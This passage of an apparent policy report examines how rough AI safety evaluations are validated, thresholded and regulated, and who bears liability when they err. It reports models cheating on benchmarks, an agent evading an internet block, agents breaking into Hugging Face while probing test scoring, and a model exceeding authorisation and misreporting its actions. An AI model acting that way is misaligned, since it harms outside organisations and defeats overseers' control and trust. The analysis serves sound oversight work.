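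Errors can also build up across the stages of a test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a test that loses 30% of its validity in creating tasks, 20% in simulating users or their surroundings, and 25% in marking, which leaves at most 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a rule of thumb for how well a score reflects the intended ability. It can't be used to correct the score itself, because errors in opposite directions can leave the number looking about right, as they may have done for SWE-bench Verified.

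The cases are more useful for judging a safety margin. Blocking both the web and later project history changed two scores in Jain's study by 14 and 21 points, so the chatbot company's ten-point margin looks small unless the company has tested how much its own scores change.

### Warning signs and quick checks

Before running any new check, the company should write down what it claims and what it tested. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend comparing the two, which often reveals a mismatch without an experiment.

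The first scores to suspect are those far from what users experience. At Poolside, an AI developer, a model in training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend. According to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, staff became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the same jump, and they soon found that the model could retrieve the reference solution from the files supplied with each task. Comparing a score with two or three others takes very little effort. The chatbot company could also watch five novices use the chatbot for an afternoon on a harmless laboratory task. It should record what they complete, because the developers METR studied show how unreliable people's impressions of AI help can be. Five people are too few to measure uplift, but enough to show whether novices understand the chatbot's answers at all.

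A result may also mislead if it changes with the prompt or the scoring rule. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating, and Jain found that models tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. A quick check is to rerun the test with two other reasonable prompts and, if the scoring is debatable, a second scoring rule. If the chatbot scores 47, 52 and 61 on the 100 questions, and the 61 did not come from cheating, the company has to use the 61, because the chatbot has shown that it can reach the danger level.

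A score also means little without a human baseline. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55.3% of people without AI succeeded at growing cells, far more than the researchers had expected. If the trial had included only the AI group, its 68.8% success rate might have looked alarming. Caban cites a benchmark on which programs that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. The chatbot company could give its questions to a few biologists and to ten novices with internet access, and calculate the score expected from guessing. If the novices average 50 with a search engine, the chatbot's 52 suggests little extra danger from this kind of knowledge, though it doesn't measure the practical help a chatbot might give in the laboratory.

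The last warning sign is a scorer that nobody has checked, whether it is a program or another AI model. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on testing AI agents, 26 did not report how far markers agreed beyond chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate common problems, so the proportion may be lower across the field. A safety team can read 30 randomly chosen passes from its own results alongside the marking rules. If a fault affects one pass in ten, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one example, though a hurried reader may not recognise it. Two people should mark the same sample separately. For marking that decides whether a company can release a model, Caban proposes an agreement score of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

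Reading the runs may also show that the model mentions being tested. If none of the 30 runs contains such a remark, the team has learned very little about evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A better check is to suppress the model's awareness and see whether its behaviour gets worse. That requires access to the model's internal activity, which the company has but outside evaluators may not.

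## Settling in advance what a rough result will trigger

A company should decide what each score will trigger before anyone knows the score. Otherwise, when a launch is two weeks away, people can usually find a reason to call a score of 52 acceptable.

Staff at METR have long argued for this. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, METR's founder, Barnes, wanted tests specific enough for companies to agree on the safeguards they would add once a model reached a given level. Barnes thought such agreements would also ease competitive pressure, because companies would worry less about a rival doing something dangerous first. People now call these promises *if-then commitments*. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes companies' safety policies as conditional red lines, which show when a company has to strengthen its security or safeguards.

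### Whether any result would change the decision

The safety lead can start by asking whoever decides on the release to write down what they would do after each possible result. If every answer is the same, the team should cancel the test and use the time for something else.

This can happen even with a fairly good test. In the earlier worked example, acting on the results of the 100 questions was slightly better than holding the chatbot back. The company could also release the chatbot only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Suppose this reduces the benefit by 2 units and cuts the harm from a dangerous model from 100 units to 10.

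| | Chance of danger | Full release | Checked customers only | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10 | 3.0 | 5 |
| After a pass | 4% | 4 | 2.4 | 5 |
| After a flag | 28% | 28 | 4.8 | 5 |

Limited release now has the lowest expected loss whatever the score, so the test has no value for this decision. It would have some value if a result could move the chance of danger below about 2%, where full release becomes the best choice, or above 30%, where holding does. These numbers are invented, and limiting release to checked customers would not make a model ten times safer if it could escape its test environment. But a team that considers only "release" and "hold" can easily overestimate how useful its test is.

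### Setting the threshold and the margin

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what written triggers can look like. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary company following the EU's Code of Practice. For each risk, the draft pairs a level of ability with the safeguards the company must have in place before it develops or releases a model that reaches that level. METR warns that the draft is not necessarily its idea of a good framework and that the safeguards may be insufficient.

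A model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time at challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. A company that expects its model to reach this level must first protect the model against theft by most attackers. Before release, the company must also check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities and monitor for misuse. A model reaches the level for AI research when it succeeds half the time at machine learning projects that take experts eight hours, or when it more than doubles researchers' speed.

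Both thresholds date from August 2025, and the best models appear to have passed them within about a year, judging by the results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. A company therefore needs the next threshold ready before its models pass the current one. METR's draft always includes at least one level beyond what the company's models can do.

For biology, the draft has no such figure and instead presumes a model is dangerous if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had adopted extra safeguards as a precaution. A laboratory uplift study could overturn that presumption. Hong and colleagues later ran such a study, but their interval was too wide to settle the matter. Comparing models this way lets a company set a threshold without knowing what a score means in the real world, but the threshold copies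 other companies' guesses.

#### Where a margin comes from

The chatbot company has used a margin of ten points below its danger level of 60 without explaining why it chose ten. It could instead set the margin by adding up the errors it can estimate. The sources of error METR lists include weak elicitation, improvements after testing, and safeguards that users get around.

Chance also affects the score. Suppose the 100 questions are a fair sample of everything that can go wrong in the laboratory procedure. A chatbot able to answer 60% of all such questions would score 52 or lower about 6% of the time, so the company might allow a margin of eight points for chance. Using 400 questions would reduce that margin to about four points.

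To estimate its elicitation error, the company could retest its last three chatbots on the same questions, using the best tools customers have built since each release. Suppose the scores rise by 6, 9 and 14 points. Three cases are too few for a reliable average, so the company uses the largest rise. Weak elicitation lowers the measured score and bad luck can lower it further, so the company adds the 14 points to its 8-point allowance for bad luck. With the resulting margin of 22 points, only a score below 38 is reassuring.

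A wider margin also flags more harmless models. With the costs in the worked example, widening it pays as long as

9.5 × (gain in sensitivity) > 4.5 × (loss in specificity),

or roughly one point of sensitivity for every two of specificity. The company doesn't know these rates for a rough test, but the formula tells it what it would have to believe to defend a narrower margin.

A margin of this size would not have covered the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score when another team gave it better tools, so testers have to use good tools themselves. A margin also can't correct a danger level that was set wrong. If novices already succeed with a chatbot that scores 30, a line at 38 is too high.

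### Ambiguous results, limited access and expiry

A score between 38 and 59 means the team can't tell whether the chatbot has reached the danger level. If the company hasn't decided in advance what an ambiguous score will trigger, it will decide once it knows which answer is convenient. For instance, Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers in its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, and it released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo Research. The company should write down that a missing or unusable result counts as ambiguous at best.

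Limited access is a natural response to an ambiguous score. METR suggests that a company could send hacking requests from unvetted users to a weaker model, and widen access gradually as it learns from monitoring. The company also has to say what evidence it will require before each expansion. Otherwise access will widen whatever the monitoring finds. This approach doesn't work for a model whose weights the company publishes, because the company can't take them back.

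Results also need an expiry date. In METR's draft, the company repeats its lighter tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each phase of later training, and before it gives the model new tools or widens access. If a model that served as a safe reference loses that status, the company has six months to find a replacement or assess every model that relied on it. Six months is a long time to rely on a rough result, since a company may release several models in that period.

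### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. Two of the main ones are the prerequisite and elicitation premises of the inability argument. On the first, the chatbot company could honestly say only that no trial supports its claim that a chatbot must answer 60 questions to guide a novice. On the second, it could say only that its testers are probably better at prompting than amateur attackers. Developers also assume that they have thought of every important threat, but the company has considered only written advice, not a chatbot that watches through a phone camera.

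Developers make further assumptions when they use today's results to argue that a model still in training will stay safe until its next test. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. They want regulation to halt development if tests show unacceptable danger or if the justification is inadequate.

That rule, read strictly, would stop the chatbot company today, along with most developers of advanced models. Supporters of a halt may welcome this, but a legislature that only wanted better tests would get a far more drastic policy than it intended. Regulators could instead require narrower access whenever a developer doesn't defend an assumption. This would provide less protection, because checking customers doesn't improve a bad proxy, but it would give developers a reason to run the missing trial.

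### A record for 20 business days

An evaluator can fit all these choices on one page. In the calendar for the February 2027 release, the outside evaluator has 20 business days, from 11 January to 5 February. The evaluator writes the first eight rows below by the third day, before asking the chatbot any questions, and the rest on the last day. The entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
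| Decision | Whether the company releases the chatbot on 22 February, and to whom |
| What we test | The version of 11 January, connected to a search engine, with and without its safety filters |
| Danger level and margin | 60 of 100, with a margin of 22 (8 for chance, 14 for elicitation) |
| Below 38 | Full release |
| 38 to 59, or no usable result | Checked customers only, with a review after three months |
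| 60 or more | No release until the company adds safeguards and we test again |
| Assumptions | We considered written advice only. No trial links these scores to novices' success. We assume that attackers prompt no better than we do. |
| Expiry | 22 May 2027, or sooner if the company trains the chatbot further or adds a tool, or if someone publishes a relevant uplift trial |
| Result | Best score 52, from three prompts. Ten novices with only a search engine averaged 31. |
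| Checks | We read 30 correct answers and found no cheating. We did not test whether the chatbot recognises tests. |
| Outcome under the rules above | Checked customers only |
| Changes and disagreements | None to the rules. One of our two biologists thinks the danger level should be 50. |

After the three days of writing, the evaluator might spend five days checking the questions and connecting the tools, seven running the test, four doing the checks and one completing the page. The company would still have ten business days before release to assess the limited-access plan as a new safeguard. If its lawyers or engineers need longer, it should prepare the plan while the test is running.

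The evaluator should send a dated copy of the first eight rows to someone outside the company. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a change to its framework, so without an outside copy nobody could tell whether the margin was cut from 22 points to five after the score of 52 came in. The last row matters because a reader who sees only the outcome would think the evaluators agreed.

### Who has to prove what

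The rule for an ambiguous result determines who carries the burden of proof. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises some evaluators' habit of presuming a model safe unless they find evidence of danger, and argues that developers should have to give evidence of safety instead.

In the worked example, what a result triggers depends on the standard of proof. After a flag from the 100 questions, the chance that the chatbot is dangerous is 28%. If officials may stop a release only when a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, they must allow the release despite the flag, and the test has no value. They would need flags from two independent tests of the same quality to reach 58%. If the company instead has to show that the chance is below 5%, the level at which the costs balance, one pass is just enough, since it lowers the chance to 4%. With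 a limit of 1%, the company would need three passes from tests that make independent errors, but rough tests of the same risk tend to miss the same models.

A strict enough burden of proof on the developer therefore amounts to a ban while all the tests are rough. That may be the right policy for the worst risks, but its supporters should argue for a ban directly, since no company could meet the standard by testing harder.

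### Whether to wait for better evidence

Governments face the same choice when they decide how much evidence a law needs. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in a 2024 article that policymakers considering "highly committal" rules should hold the risks behind them to a high standard of evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, add that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of catastrophic AI risk. Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress made a similar argument against SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed.

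They have a good case, because rules that restrict products are hard to reverse and rough tests can mislead. A legislature that had banned models because of their scores on written biology tests, for instance, would have relied on a link that Hong and colleagues did not find in their trial.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence leans towards reassurance, for several reasons:

- Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.
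- Researchers find it easier to measure some harms than others. A company can train a model to stop insulting a group of people, for example, while subtler bias remains.
- A good record can precede a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded on the tenth, and that record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

The tobacco and fossil fuel precedents are a reason to look at who is asking for more evidence about AI, and five of the 2024 article's 17 authors reportedly had undisclosed ties to companies. The precedents don't show that the request is wrong, since people also ask for more evidence when there is too little.

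Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between two types of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process regulation* governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to document risks. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it makes process rules more urgent, because these are less burdensome and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

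By this distinction, a law requiring the one-page record would be process regulation, while a law banning any chatbot that scored 60 would be substantive regulation. The rough test is good enough to justify requiring the record now, but it is not clearly good enough to justify the ban. Even defenders of high evidentiary standards might accept that. The 2024 article itself called for registration, testing and incident reporting, though it gave regulators no particular role in them.

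Casper and colleagues also explain why few companies will keep such a record voluntarily. Lawyers commonly advise staff not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may use the document in court. If every company has to keep the record, none is at a disadvantage, and courts and the public can compare how carefully different developers worked. Critics reply that the paperwork is a burden and that the documents will lead to stricter rules later. The burden is small for a developer that already runs these tests, and any stricter rules will come from lawmakers finding something worrying in the documents.

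### The case against evaluation regimes

Gabriel Alfour, who started a lobbying campaign at the advocacy group ControlAI, complains in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, he argues that testing organisations such as Apollo Research, METR and the UK institute do harm, for three reasons.

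Apollo Research's account of how its work is supposed to reduce risk assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action after worrying results. "There is no such regulation," Alfour writes. He argues that testing therefore achieves little and draws effort away from passing such laws. He adds that, as far as he knows, no outside evaluation has ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model.

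He also thinks that testers reverse the burden of proof by letting companies proceed until someone demonstrates danger. Finally, he objects that testers depend on the companies for access and often share staff and friends with them. He quotes METR's chief executive, who said that METR's early work under confidentiality agreements was not "meaningful oversight".

#### Testing the objection against the laws in force

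Alfour's claim that no such regulation exists was too strong even when he made it, and it is weaker now.

| What Apollo Research assumed | EU | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law demands independent audits | Partly. The Code requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions, but companies don't have to sign it. | No. Companies only describe how they use outsiders. | Yes, from 2028, but the audit checks whether companies comply with the Act and their own frameworks. |
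| The law demands action after a worrying result | Partly. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, and under Article 93 of the AI Act the Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal. | Only the action that a company's own framework promises (New York from 2027). | Only the action that a company's own framework promises, from 2028. |

As the lower row shows, state officials in the United States can enforce a trigger only if the company has written it into its framework in definite terms. Whether Alfour's objection applies to a company therefore depends on how it words its triggers, and companies have reasons to keep the wording vague.

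Alfour's claim about diverted effort is harder to test, because nobody can observe which laws would have passed without the testers. People who replied to the post argued that lawmakers find it easier to pass a rule when the means to enforce it already exist, and one thought evaluators had been instrumental in getting the current laws passed. METR's draft framework, which helps companies write the documents the Code requires, supports the first point. Alfour could answer that the laws that passed mostly require documents, while the stricter SB 1047 failed, but Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing it had nothing to do with evaluators.

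One sympathetic reader worried that telling an official who knows little about AI that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may leave the official more complacent than saying nothing. A tester can reduce this danger by putting the expiry date next to the result, though busy officials may still remember only the result.

The point about independence is the strongest. OpenAI had to approve METR's publication on GPT-5.6 Sol, and companies still decide how much time most outside evaluators get for testing. The Commission can now test a model without the company's voluntary cooperation, but few other evaluators can.

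### Whether results have changed releases

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which press reports did not identify. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

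This is the clearest recent case of test results stopping a release, and OpenAI lost a planned product launch as a result. But the tests were OpenAI's own, so the case doesn't contradict Alfour's claim about outside evaluations. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed the threshold it used, and outsiders can't tell whether it set that threshold before or after seeing the results.

OpenAI treated cyber risk differently. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find new flaws and attack secure systems without human help. OpenAI still released it in September, though Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. So reaching OpenAI's highest level triggered limited access, a real constraint but a milder one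 than some readers might expect from the word "critical".

The UK AI Security Institute also found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The Next Web reported that it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and reported the result more than three weeks after the model came out. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew the result before the release. Either way, OpenAI released Astra but held back another model, although both did worse than their predecessors at staying within their authority. OpenAI may have had good reasons, such as safeguards that worked for one model and not the other, but a published trigger would have let outsiders check.

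OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model was also "critical" for cybersecurity and was OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI increased monitoring and made its filters stricter. Neither article reports how the model did on the two evaluations that had counted against GPT-6.1.

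According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 20 September, 15 minutes after an agent in training got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A written rule that such an alert stops the run automatically could have prevented most of that delay, although it would also have stopped runs after false alarms. After the incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it was confident in its safeguards. Bloomberg reports that it has since resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

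#### Anthropic's promise and its later delay

Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The change illustrates the weakness of any voluntary trigger, since the company that wrote it can remove it when it becomes burdensome. It also supports Barnes's point about competition, because Anthropic tied its willingness to pause to what its rivals were doing.

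Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November and move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Johnson (2026) calls this a release delay in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and other accounts make clear that the six weeks apply to training.

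Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the training delay as a precaution rather than a response to any particular safety risk. On these accounts, Anthropic's leaders slowed down based on their general judgement, and no test score crossing a threshold triggered the training delay.

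A company that relies on general judgement can respond to things nobody thought to test, such as the summer's break-ins, but outsiders can't predict its decisions or hold it to them. Johnson reports that Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but there is no public measure of what would satisfy him. His plans for the next step are more definite. According to Entrepreneur, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to develop more powerful ones, and Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days. He also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, KTVU reports. A fixed wait doesn't depend on accurate tests, and 60 to 90 days would give evaluators time to run tests that can't be done in a week.

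## Establishing who pays when a rough result is wrong

A company that relies on a rough result usually bears only part of the loss when the result is wrong. If a dangerous model passes, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, and the rules that could make the company compensate them have large gaps. If a safe model fails, the company loses sales and its customers lose a useful tool, but no rule requires the company to compensate them. A company that expects to pay almost nothing for a missed danger has little financial reason to act on its own test.

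### Who bears each kind of error

The best-documented victims of false reassurance in 2026 are organisations that AI agents broke into while developers believed the agents were safely contained. Nobody seems to know the total damage. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. Uuk also describes an open letter in which The Future Society, other campaign groups and several researchers told EU leaders that AI systems had escaped their developers' control and attacked European IT systems.

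Businesses that build products on a model depend on the developer's tests, and some can't run their own. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school whose licence for a new AI platform banned any "test or review". The vendor dropped the clause after last-minute negotiations. US government guidance requires federal agencies to keep the right to test AI tools that they use in high-stakes settings, but a small company that accepts a developer's standard terms may not notice a ban on testing.

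False alarms are harder to document because a model that stays off the market causes no harm, whether or not it was dangerous. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's seven-week delay after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra prevented an accident or was unnecessary.

False alarms also harm legitimate users. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so most professional network defenders have to work without them. Biologists have faced precautionary safeguards on several leading models since 2025. If models of that generation gave novices no meaningful help, which Hong and colleagues' trial could not determine, biologists have put up with these restrictions without any benefit.

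Smaller developers escape most of the direct burden of the state laws. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But testing costs much the same whatever the size of the company. If a serious outside assessment costs $400,000, it would take 0.02% of the chatbot company's $2 billion annual revenue, but 4% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $10 million. A customer or insurer that demands such an assessment from every developer would therefore favour large ones.

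### When the test itself does the damage

METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, so Hugging Face at first had to deal with an intruder it could not identify.

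If OpenAI has compensated Hugging Face, neither company seems to have made it public. METR's investigation into what happened used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR spent them on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. OpenAI therefore bore that part of the investigation's cost, but METR depended on the company it was investigating for its main tool.

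Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Some victims may therefore have gone months without knowing where an intrusion came from. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

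Neither company has blamed a deadline, and even a careful team can misconfigure a test. But a team that is behind schedule may be tempted to save time on containment, because a containment failure doesn't affect the score.

These accidents also reduced testing. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations. If a company releases a model during such a halt, the public bears the extra risk.

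State transparency laws do little for people harmed by a test. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face probably wouldn't qualify. Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, giving someone a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer owes no transparency report at that stage.

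### The EU's new rules on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) rewrites the European Union's rules on defective products so that they clearly cover software. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, so they cover the chatbot due on 22 February 2027. Models already on sale stay under the 1985 rules.

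European Union lawmakers wrote in the recitals that software is a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers, but that information is not a product. The chatbot company could argue that its chatbot only supplied information, as a textbook does. The injured person would reply that the software was defective because it should have refused to help, and a court will have to decide between the two arguments.

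The Directive lets people, but not companies, claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for work. Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its own costs even if it had applied in July.

A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the recitals, a warning can't make a defective product safe. Disclosing that the 100 questions are unvalidated may protect the company against a charge of misleading the public under SB 53, but it would not defeat a claim under the Directive. The company still owes the full amount if a criminal also contributed to the harm, but the injured person would first have to show that a product open to such misuse was defective.

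The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

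The company's one-page test record could therefore end up in court. In the invented example, a claimant's lawyer would read aloud that the score was 52 and that one biologist thought the danger level should be 50. This supports Casper and colleagues' warning that lawyers discourage staff from writing dangers down. However, a company with no record would have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

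#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the *development risk defence*, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence seems to suit a company that relied on a rough test because no better one existed, but the legal standard is objective. The score of 52 shows only that the company's own team did not discover the defect, which doesn't prove that nobody could have.

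The claimant could point out that, a year before the chatbot's release, Hong and colleagues had published a method for measuring how much AI helps novices. The company could reply that Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to measure the effect, so even the best available method might have missed the danger.

A manufacturer can also lose the defence after release. The relevant knowledge includes what scientists learn while the product remains in the manufacturer's control, and a product stays in its control as long as the manufacturer can update it. The company runs the chatbot on its own servers and can change it at any time, so the chatbot is still in its control. In the earlier example, a university group found in May 2027 that chatbots scoring 45 helped novices. The defence might therefore cover an accident in April but not the same accident in June.

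The development risks defence is weaker still when a model does something its developer never expected. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" for the resulting harm. *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, a journal article on the draft Directive, questions whether the defence suits products that contain AI.

Member states can also withdraw the defence. They may keep existing laws that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and they may introduce new ones for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies it. The outcome of a claim could therefore depend on which country's law applies.

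A manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service. This exemption would cover most harm from pre-release tests. It might not apply if the company was already using the model for its own commercial work in the EU.

### Whether compliance or an audit helps in a US court

California's disclosure duties do not protect a company from lawsuits. The duties in SB 53 add to those under other laws and leave existing rights and remedies intact. Illinois's law has almost the same clause and expressly gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which go to the state. Someone harmed by the chatbot would have to sue under ordinary law, for example by proving that the company was negligent.

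Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "safe-harbor provision" in all three states' laws, which lets developers comply through a designated equivalent standard. In Illinois, a developer who meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the state's Act. The provision doesn't affect a victim's claim, though a safety lead could easily misread the phrase to mean that it does. The three laws follow a common template, so courts in New York would probably treat compliance similarly.

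According to the law firm Pillsbury, the first version of California's SB 813 was a "certification shield" that would have given developers with certified systems an affirmative defence against some civil claims. Such a defence can defeat a claim even if the victim proves the facts. The enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, instead makes an audit that follows a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

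The change matters a lot while tests are rough. Under the first version, a certificate based on the 100 questions could have left an injured person with no claim because an unvalidated test had missed the danger. Now a company can show the audit to the court as evidence of its care, and the injured person can show that the questions measured the wrong thing. The state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria, so the chatbot company can't use even this limited help in February 2027 unless the state publishes them early.

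### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Many businesses hold a commercial general liability policy, which pays if they injure someone or damage property. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

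According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers any learning system or model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The chatbot plainly meets this definition, as does almost any product built on the chatbot. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) in July had seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use the clauses.

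The exclusions may not always protect insurers. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* explains that courts tend to read exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer may still have to defend a business against a claim that combines AI with other allegations. The law firm Fenwick compares the change with cyber insurance, where insurers first covered attacks under policies that didn't mention them, then excluded them, and then sold separate policies for them.

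If separate AI policies become common, insurers could reward good testing with lower premiums. They would need to know how often models that pass a test go on to cause harm, and they can't learn that from a rough test. Until then, the exclusions matter most to small businesses that build on a model. A large developer can pay a €5 million claim from its own funds, but a company with ten employees may go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid.

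### Outside evaluators

The Directive's list of those who owe compensation includes manufacturers, importers, distributors and similar businesses, but not evaluators who wrongly pass a model. Neither SB 813 nor the Illinois law gives evaluators immunity or makes them compensate injured people. California can suspend a recognised auditor for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or security failures, but that doesn't compensate victims. A victim could sue the evaluator for negligence, but would probably have to persuade a court that the evaluator owed a duty to strangers as well as to its client.

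The developer is in a better position to sue because it has a contract with the evaluator. If the evaluator wrongly flags the chatbot and the launch slips by a month, the developer can point to lost sales and perhaps to a broken promise of competent work. The evaluator therefore has more to fear from a false alarm than from false reassurance, even though a missed danger does far more harm. The contract can correct this by ruling out claims over findings the evaluator reached in good faith.

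The agreement should also settle who pays if the model damages someone else's systems during the test. A small nonprofit evaluator can't cover such a loss, and its general insurance may exclude it. The developer knows the model best and gains most from the release, so it is the natural one to promise to cover this damage. The evaluator should still pay for damage caused by its own carelessness, for example if it ignored agreed containment rules.

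Evaluators have little legal protection if they speak out. The whistleblower rules in SB 53 probably don't cover staff at outside organisations. Illinois law lets a developer require auditors to keep its information confidential, review documents on its premises and take no copies. It also bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other. Free credits for a developer's models probably wouldn't count, although they could make an evaluator reluctant to offend the developer.

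### One accident under each rule

Suppose the chatbot scores 52 and the company sells access only to checked customers, as its written rules require. One customer is a small software firm that builds a study app on the chatbot. The firm passes the check, but nobody checks the app's users. In June 2027 an untrained user follows the app's advice on a laboratory procedure at home and causes an accident with losses of 10 million, in euros or dollars depending on the place:

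- neighbours' injuries: 4 million
- neighbours' private belongings: 1 million
- ruined equipment and lost trade at the company next door: 3 million
- the app firm's refunds and lost sales: 2 million

The table assumes that the chatbot was defective and leaves out AI Act fines, which compensate nobody.

| Situation | Victims recover | Those who suffered the losses bear | The state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
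| EU, under the Directive | 5 million | 5 million | Nothing |
| EU, if the development risk defence succeeds | Nothing | 10 million | Nothing |
| EU, in a country that has withdrawn the defence | 5 million | 5 million | Nothing |
| EU, if the accident happened in a test before release | Nothing | 10 million | Nothing |
| California, if the company followed its framework | Up to 8 million, if they prove negligence | At least 2 million | Nothing |
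| California, if the company broke its framework | Up to 8 million, if they prove negligence | At least 2 million | Up to 1 million |

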